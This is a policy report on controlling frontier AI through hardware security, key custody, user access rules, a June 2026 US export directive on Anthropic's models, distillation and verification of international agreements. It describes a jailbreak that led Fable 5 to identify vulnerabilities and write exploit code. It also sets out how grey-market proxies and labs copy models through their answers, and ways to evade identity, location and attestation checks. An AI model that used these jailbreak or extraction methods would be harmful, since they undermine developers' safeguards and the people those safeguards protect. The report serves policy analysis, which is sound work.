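A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect attempts to open it and then erases the secrets inside. Banks already use small devices of this kind to guard payment keys. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, which includes the AI chip's computing cores and memory as well as its key store. It lets each organisation choose the mechanisms.

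Protecting a key is much easier than protecting a working AI system. A rack of 72 chips, each drawing around 1,000 watts, produces at least 72 kilowatts of heat, so its enclosure would need openings for coolant as well as for power and cables. Technicians would have to replace broken parts without setting off the sensors. A false alarm could erase the weights from a machine serving customers, although the developer could restore them from another copy.

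A less ambitious option is to enclose a small processor that supervises the AI chip. Ansari reviewed a proposal in which this processor monitors all instructions and data going in and out. The processor would be easier to protect than a whole rack, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that building on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and that widespread use would take another four. On that schedule, the controls would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

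### Why location still matters to the control-based approach

Encryption and key custody still protect weights on disks and switched-off machines, even from a host with physical access. The protection is weaker when the broker must use a remote machine's signed report to decide whether the machine is safe to receive the key. With current hardware, that report is strong evidence only if nobody hostile has been able to open that machine or any other machine the broker would accept.

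Cryptographic control therefore still depends on location, though in a narrower sense than in export rules. The country matters because its government can force its way into the building. Within that country, it matters who has had access to each server since it left the factory. A well-guarded room abroad may be safer than a shared data centre at home where contractors come and go, and a report that a chip is in the right city doesn't show how well the server is guarded or who has had access to it. Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

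Better hardware could make this less important. The first improvement to look for is full-server memory encryption that changes with every write and detects altered or replayed data. AI chips that receive keys directly and enforce their own isolation would remove the main processor as a weak point. Tamper-responsive enclosures would then have to survive attacks by independent laboratories with the time and equipment of a state. Even if all of this worked, the developer would still have to trust the manufacturer, and a determined state might eventually open the chip itself. Guards would then mainly need to notice an attack before it succeeded, which is much easier if the attack takes months rather than minutes.

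Until then, a developer hosting a frontier model abroad needs a custody record for every approved server. If the guards lose sight of a server, the broker should stop sending it keys immediately. Passing attestation again does not restore trust, because the host may have extracted the signing key in the meantime. The developer should replace the processor, or wait until the manufacturer can give it new keys that don't depend on the old ones.

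## Deciding who may use the model

A developer can keep its weights in a guarded building at home and still sell the model's answers over the internet to customers all over the world. An adversary can therefore benefit from the model without holding a copy of the weights. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country asking an American model for missile guidance code. Guards and encryption don't prevent this, because the model is running as its owner intended, so the developer has to control who uses it.

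### Sorting users

Rules about place and rules about people can treat the same user differently. A Canadian engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa is in a permitted country but is a foreign national under US export rules. An American on a business trip to Shanghai is not a foreign national but is outside the permitted countries.

| Basis for access | What the provider checks | A way around it |
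|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, phone number, payment card | Send requests through a computer in a permitted country |
| Account | Login and pattern of use | Share, resell or steal the account |
| Identity | Documents or a live face scan | Use forged papers, or pay a real person to take the check |
| Nationality | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Use a company login that covers staff of many nationalities |
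| Vetted status | The organisation and its purpose | Work for an approved organisation, or steal its login |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells people in China access to American models, which the developers don't offer there. Some suppliers provide foreign phone numbers or forged identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the identity checks in person.

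Nationality is especially hard to check because many businesses connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). The provider sees that a request came from a company's server but not which employee made it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a nationality rule may require companies to trace every internal tool and automated workflow that sends prompts to the restricted model, and to find out which foreign staff and contractors can use each one. A rule based on where the customer has its headquarters, like the November 2026 rule on renting chips, requires checking only one location per customer.

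Vetting is most useful where the same request could be harmless or dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers, but the atlas could also have helped someone design paralysing toxins. Anthropic concluded that screening software can't reliably judge intent in such cases, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

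### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic was already sorting users this way when it released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The department also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports.

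Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its older models stayed available.

The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort.

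In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

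Anthropic's later tests support its view of the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

However, those tests covered only what this one jailbreak had revealed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A broader jailbreak could have given the public those abilities. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. This risk was a reason to worry about the safeguards, but it did little to justify restricting access by nationality, since an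 American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used either ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

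Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might control:

- **Weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Answers.** An answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
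- **Access.** This is the weakest fit, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers.

The letter covered access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the deemed export rule, which covers foreign nationals inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology, and that a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But the rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

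Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later. In a release, BIS (2026) describes its November rule as covering remote access to chips and servers, so that rule does not settle whether using a model is an export.

### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access.

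Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

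Anthropic published more detail about its side of the agreement. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

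Spencer Fane notes that the 30 June letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other developers also can't tell from the letter what would trigger a similar order. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI nevertheless limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request.

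### Fast enforcement without a way to sort users

The directive took effect much faster than any chip control could. Officials wrote to one American company that ran the model itself and faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. They did not have to find hardware or persuade a foreign government. The same order would not have restricted the use of a stolen copy, or of a model whose developer had no staff or assets within reach of US law.

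The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, but the company shut the model down for everyone, including the US citizens the order was meant to leave alone, because that was the safest way to obey. The shutdown does not show that sorting users by nationality is impossible. Anthropic had 90 minutes on a Friday evening to comply, and Anthropic said the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. With that many users, even a fairly accurate check would make many mistakes. If it wrongly admitted one in 1,000 of 50 million foreign users, the company would have committed 50,000 violations.

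The 26 June letter is a better template for such orders, because a provider can restore access to a list of organisations without checking each employee's passport. The letter still took two weeks to agree, and this approach suits a product with a few hundred customers much better than a public chatbot. An official who wants to keep the option of restricting a model should therefore require the developer to maintain, before any emergency, a tested list of priority users such as hospitals and power companies. The official should also exempt the developer's own security staff from the start, since they have to fix the flaw.

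### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and laboratories routinely do it with their own models. A competitor can do it without permission by sending another company's model millions of questions and training on the replies. Tight limits on outgoing data do not prevent this, because the company sells access to the model's answers.

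Anthropic has published the most detailed figures:

| Disclosure in 2026 | Who Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Operators linked to Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| September | Operators linked to Alibaba, May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |

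The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the June figures from a letter to US lawmakers that Uren describes, and the September figures from ThePrint. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice. At the peak of the later campaign, the accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 800 per account, far more than most people would type.

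In September, Anthropic reported attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since its February disclosure and described how they obtain the data:

- **Proxy services.** Known as "transfer stations", these open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys, and pass on requests from China.
- **Bought conversations.** Proxy operators often save their customers' exchanges without asking and sell them. A laboratory can train on these without ever contacting Anthropic.
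- **Redirected users.** Some laboratories secretly sent their own users' questions to Claude and kept the answers.

Distillation is hardest to stop with identity checks when laboratories buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Professors, programmers and hobbyists in China pay proxy operators for access for their own reasons, and the operators can sell the records of their work. Uren reports that customers pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices, partly because selling the records helps to cover the cost. Some of the exchanges that pass through a proxy may be ordinary work that no laboratory has bought, so the total number of exchanges is an uncertain measure of distillation.

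A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) makes broader accusations, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. Its timeline is puzzling, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so R1 could not have been trained on either model's outputs, though later versions of V3 might explain part of the list.

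The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers could harm honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches all the copiers but also flags 1% of everyone else. About ten honest customers would get worse answers for each copier caught. A provider should investigate a flagged account before degrading its service, especially if the customer uses the model for medicine or security.

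### How much ability the answers transfer

Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. But it probably does not transfer everything. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper about distillation in general, calls it a "lossy projection" of the original model's behaviour. A student model can match its teacher on the main test and still lack abilities that the test does not measure.

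An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives some idea of how much the result depends on the task. It compared training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models with training it on questions and final answers alone.

| Training data | Easier maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
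| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions raised scores greatly on the easier problems but by only one to five percentage points on the harder ones. Part of the gain on easy problems may have come from learning how to set out an answer, since the starting score was so low. These results support the doubters only weakly, because a model with 3 billion weights may be too small to learn harder maths this way, and the Chinese laboratories have much larger models and experienced engineers.

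The volume of data does not settle the question either. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure held 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model. But a model can learn more from a good worked example than from the same amount of ordinary web text, especially late in training.

The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights in July. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 late in its development, but with so little time they are unlikely to explain most of its ability. Data from earlier Claude models may have contributed more. Only Moonshot could test this properly, by comparing K3 with a version trained without any of the copied data.

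A licensing official can reasonably treat distillation as a way for competitors to catch up faster on particular skills, such as coding. It is less valuable to them than stolen weights, which would provide the whole model at once. Developers can make distillation less effective by hiding the model's detailed reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, though it still learned something, and Anthropic reports that laboratories keep finding new prompts to extract the hidden reasoning.

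### When a similar model is free to download

Access rules also lose much of their effect once anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, has open weights. The June directive could not withdraw it, and people who already had the files could keep using them however the US government classified Fable 5.

Keeping a closed model secret therefore protects only the capabilities that the best open model lacks. The AI Diffusion Rule's moving threshold was based on this idea. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the best closed models on the market. The gap varies by task and is wider if the leading laboratories' stronger, unreleased models are counted. If open models were six months behind on finding software flaws, keeping a new closed model secret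 would give defenders about six months to fix the flaws it could find. That time could be very valuable to a power grid or a bank, but the protection is temporary unless the developer keeps improving the model.

Open models are also harder to keep safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The researchers did this to both an open model and a closed one, using the closed model's official fine-tuning service. The developer of a closed model can monitor that service and close an abuser's account, but nobody can do this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

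Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can push people towards models and providers that nobody monitors. Signs of this appeared after the directive. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls", and that the US defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers. These are marketing claims, so they are weak evidence of how many customers switched.

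Gomes would prefer to put safeguards in the chips, so that weights could circulate widely while the hardware limited their use. The millions of chips already in use would lack these safeguards, and a host with physical access to newer chips might defeat the safeguards in them.

Before restricting a model, officials should test whether the best open-weight models can do the dangerous task that worries them. Anthropic proposes a similar test for jailbreaks, which starts with how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools do. If an open model can already do the task, restricting the closed one will mostly inconvenience honest users. If none can, officials should restrict that ability to vetted users and repeat the test whenever a stronger open model comes out.

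## Making the arrangement enforceable between states

A court can order a developer, its data centre or its regulator to comply when all three are in one country, but no court can order any of the three to comply when the model's owner is in one state, the host is in another, and the official checking the arrangement answers to a third. Each government can also overrule the companies in its territory. Designers of the arrangement therefore have to work out what each side could still do if another stopped cooperating.

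### If a host state seizes a data centre

Suppose an American developer serves a closed model from 10,000 H100 chips abroad. The weights are encrypted on disk, and the key broker and its staff are in the United States. The host state's soldiers then take over the building.

The stored weights are the easiest to protect. The developer tells the broker to refuse every request from the site, which leaves the host with files it cannot read. If each site's copy has its own data key, the developer can destroy that site's key to keep it from leaking, without losing any other copy.

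The running machines are a bigger problem because they have already decrypted the weights. If the soldiers cut the power, the memory loses its contents, so the host would want to keep the machines on. It could continue using the model through its normal interface and look for a software flaw that exposes the weights. To fit an interposer, the host would normally have to switch a server off, and the server would then need the key again. Once the broker refuses all requests, the host can't get the key, even with a forged attestation.

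A host that prepares in secret is more dangerous than one that sends soldiers first. If it forged an attestation weeks earlier, it already has the data key and can read the weights whatever the broker does.

The chips will run any other model. At about 20 chips per copy, 10,000 H100s could run 500 copies of Kimi K3. They could also train a new model, and at 40% of their peak speed would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a closed model. Location checks would not detect either use, because the chips would still be in the country they were licensed for.

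| Arrangement before the seizure | What the host gets | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad, frontier weights at home | Working chips | The secrecy of the weights |
| Readable weights on site | Working chips and a full copy of the model | Its own copy, no longer secret |
| Encrypted weights on site, keys abroad | Working chips, unreadable files, and a running model until the machines restart | Secrecy, unless the host extracts the weights from a running machine |
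| The same, with hourly permission for the model to run | Working chips, unreadable files, and the model for up to an hour | Secrecy, with much less time for an attack |
| The same, with chips that also need renewable permission | Chips that slow down or stop when their permission runs out | Secrecy, and some control over the computing power |

The last row depends on chips that nobody yet makes in a form that would withstand a state.

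The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a seizure. If the broker stops releasing keys as soon as it loses contact, a cut cable could eventually shut down a hospital's service, but if it waits a day for confirmation, the host has that day to work on the running machines. A reasonable compromise is to refuse new keys immediately and let existing permissions run for an hour or two while somebody reaches the guards.

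### Whose cooperation each approach needs

Enforcing location rules requires inspectors with visas and access to buildings, and customs officers who open the right crates and stop shipments. The host government controls most of this and can withdraw its consent.

The exporting government can also give up its own power to impose security conditions. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that Emirati companies can now buy advanced chips and host frontier models without the security conditions in earlier licences. Those licences had also limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. The November rule on remote access has since restored a control on large Chinese customers, but a developer that wants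 guards, inspections or cryptographic keys held by an outside party at an Emirati site may now have to obtain them by contract.

Cryptographic rules depend much less on the host's consent than location rules do, and much more on the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a foreign official who checks their attestations is trusting a company that the US government can give orders to. An American official would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips.

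Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this dependence. The manufacturer could disclose its design, so that inspectors could scan sample chips to check that they match it. A verifier that both sides choose might also be able to replace the manufacturer in approving the chip's firmware. Neither method would remove accidental flaws. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

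### China's complaint about Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The United States had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

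The regulator attributed its claim to unnamed American AI experts, which is weak evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. It also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking on exported chips. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time, so proposing location checks was enough to make China question chips already on sale.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August. The reply argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because one flaw could expose every chip. Its main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip to which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

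The Clipper chip is a good reason to be wary of secret access and centrally held keys, but it is a weaker argument against location checks, which can work without letting anyone read a customer's data or stop the chip. Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". It has since said it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, and customers who can't buy chips any other way have little freedom to refuse.

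A buyer in Beijing would have to examine the chip's hardware and firmware to confirm Nvidia's denial. CSIS warns that suspicion alone could drive customers to other suppliers. It compares the H20 with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying partly because they feared American control through its software. The risk of losing AI chip customers is limited for now because few alternatives are as good, but each new control gives buyers another reason to fund competing chips.

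### European and Gulf fears of being cut off

European governments were affected more directly in June 2026, when the US directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described this as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were among those calling access to frontier models "critical infrastructure".

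Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive may have reflected a real security concern, so Europe should not read it as a deliberate kill switch against itself or any other ally. A European hospital would still need a fallback, because it would lose the service whatever Washington intended.

*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) argues that hosting chips and data in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations, but would not stop the United States from cutting off American services that run there. It cites earlier cases, such as Adobe suspending its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. It recommends favouring European suppliers in public procurement, making it easier to switch providers, and reserving some publicly funded computing power for European models.

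Some of these efforts began before the directive. The European Commission had announced a package to strengthen European chips, cloud services and open-source AI. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plan to design what they call the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the directive will encourage more such projects and push poorer countries towards open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

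Gulf states have worried more about chips than about models. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders had grown frustrated with the United States by early summer because promised exports had stalled. Gulf investors have since put money into French as well as American technology. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, increased its commitment to a Paris data centre built around the French company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. Just Security takes this as a sign that Gulf states want options outside the American and Chinese systems. This evidence is indirect, and nothing ties either investment to the June directive.

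A government that wants to keep essential services running should choose which cut-off to guard against. An open-weight model on domestic machines protects it if a foreign developer withdraws a model or withholds the keys. The government would still need foreign chips for expansion and repairs, even if it trained its own model on Nvidia hardware. For a hospital network, a tested open-weight fallback is much cheaper than a national frontier model and would be ready sooner, but it would not replace the best closed model for tasks such as finding new software flaws.

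### Checking declared chips under an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want evidence that the other state was complying, as well as protection against the other's companies. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that each state uses its declared chips as it says and checking that it has no large undeclared uses, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

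Inspectors could begin counting declared chips with existing methods. Each state would list its data centres and chips, and foreign inspectors would visit, count the machines and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could do this immediately if they gave inspectors access. Inspectors could also track random samples of new chips from the factory to their destruction.

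Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates. A security feature called secure boot would restrict each chip to approved system software, which would record the chip's work and sign a certificate. A certificate could state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a particular text. If the software cannot be turned off without leaving evidence, the owner cannot simply skip the certificate for a forbidden job.

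Neither state would hand its weights and training data to the other, so the checks have to run inside protected hardware that releases little more than a pass or a fail. One option is a small trusted cluster, where the verifying state supplies and secures the chips and the inspected state controls what information leaves the cluster. The cluster can rerun random parts of a declared training run to check whether the results match.

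This cluster also reduces the need to trust the maker of the inspected chips, whose signing keys a state might extract to forge certificates. Devices outside the chips can also help reduce this need by recording the data that passes between the chips or the power the chips use.

Inspectors would then compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs account for 6.5 million, 700,000 are unexplained. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, those hours are enough for about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, and if they do, the power records should show it.

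### Finding chips that nobody declared

Workload certificates cannot reveal undeclared chips. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, supplies a valid certificate for each, and trains a forbidden model on 10,000 others in an unmarked building. The declared chips would pass every check. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so if an agreement catches 99% of violations on declared chips but finds only half of all hidden sites, the state would use a hidden site and have roughly a 50% chance of being caught.

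*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how enforcement might fail and concludes that hidden chips are the hardest part. It uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China without a named owner, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Many chips with known owners still have no known location. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific sites, but it looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

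Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that disguised its cooling might hide a much larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

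How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. One proposal would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup>, and two set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% of peak speed.

| Hidden chips | What a satellite might see | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
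|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> fairly well by finding the large sites, but a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would require them to find sites that look like ordinary buildings. A developer could also split training across several hidden sites. Ansari notes that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. The limits would have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

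The best remedy is to track chips before anyone can hide them. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, states would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. They would also need whistleblower programmes and interviews. Hidden data centres depend on engineers, suppliers and electricians, who may reveal sites that satellites miss.

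### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that human methods such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could offer some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly judges that most of the methods it reviews need years of research. Its main exception is a secure processor that supervises an AI chip. In November 2024, it estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had built the leading design for such a processor or tested it against physical attacks.

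Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware. A rating of "near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Ready now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Ready now with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion |
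| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Ready now for finding large sites; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Chip registries | Near-term; analysis of trade data is ready now |
| **Verification** | |
| Attesting workloads with TEEs | Needs research |
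| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research |
| Signed records from a supervising processor | Needs research |
| Remote attestation linked to a renewable licence | Near-term using commercial TEEs; needs research against states |
| Joint approval of training by several governments | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Ready now |
| **Enforcement** | |
| Cloud companies refusing customers | Ready now |
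| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Export controls | Ready now |
| Licences for large training runs | Ready now for reporting; hardware enforcement needs research |
| Controls on chip factories and their suppliers | Ready now for monitoring and equipment limits; near-term for full production control |

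These are one researcher's judgements from published work, so secret projects may be further ahead. They still show a negotiator that nearly everything ready now depends on inspectors, companies or customs officers. Ansari considers six mechanisms central to a treaty among many states. Four of them need research, and the other two are inspections and controls on the chip supply chain.

Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing could become too widespread to control between about 2032 and 2036, around when the missing hardware might come into common use. Governments that want the hardware should therefore fund prototypes now, but should not sign an agreement that depends on them. Avellar suggests using export controls as a trial, because they need many of the same checks. These checks only detect violations, so the parties also have to agree on how to respond to what inspectors find.

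### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chip. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control a necessary part of the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block produces a random number, the licensing authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts off its part of the chip and the calculations fail. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only half a percent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari doubts that blocks this small could also resist side-channel attacks.

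An allowance limits how much work a chip does, but not what kind. To limit both, Baker and colleagues suggest combining licences with workload certificates, so that the authority renews a licence only if the certificates show permitted work. A hidden cluster would then become useless when its allowances ran out. This would close the gap that certificates leave by themselves, but only for new chips. Older chips would keep working, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

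The length of the licence determines how much a thief or a hostile host can do with the chips. A state that seized 10,000 H100-class chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before they stopped if their licences had 90 days left, and about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> if they had seven. Under a milder scheme that Ansari attributes to RAND, unlicensed chips would keep running at 1% of their normal speed, so the 10,000 would have the computing power of 100.

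Short licences make Nvidia's objection more serious. An attacker who knocked the licensing authority offline for a week could stop every chip on a seven-day licence, including those in hospitals and air-traffic systems. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips indefinitely. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the chip's permanent circuitry, so the authority could not replace that key after a theft.

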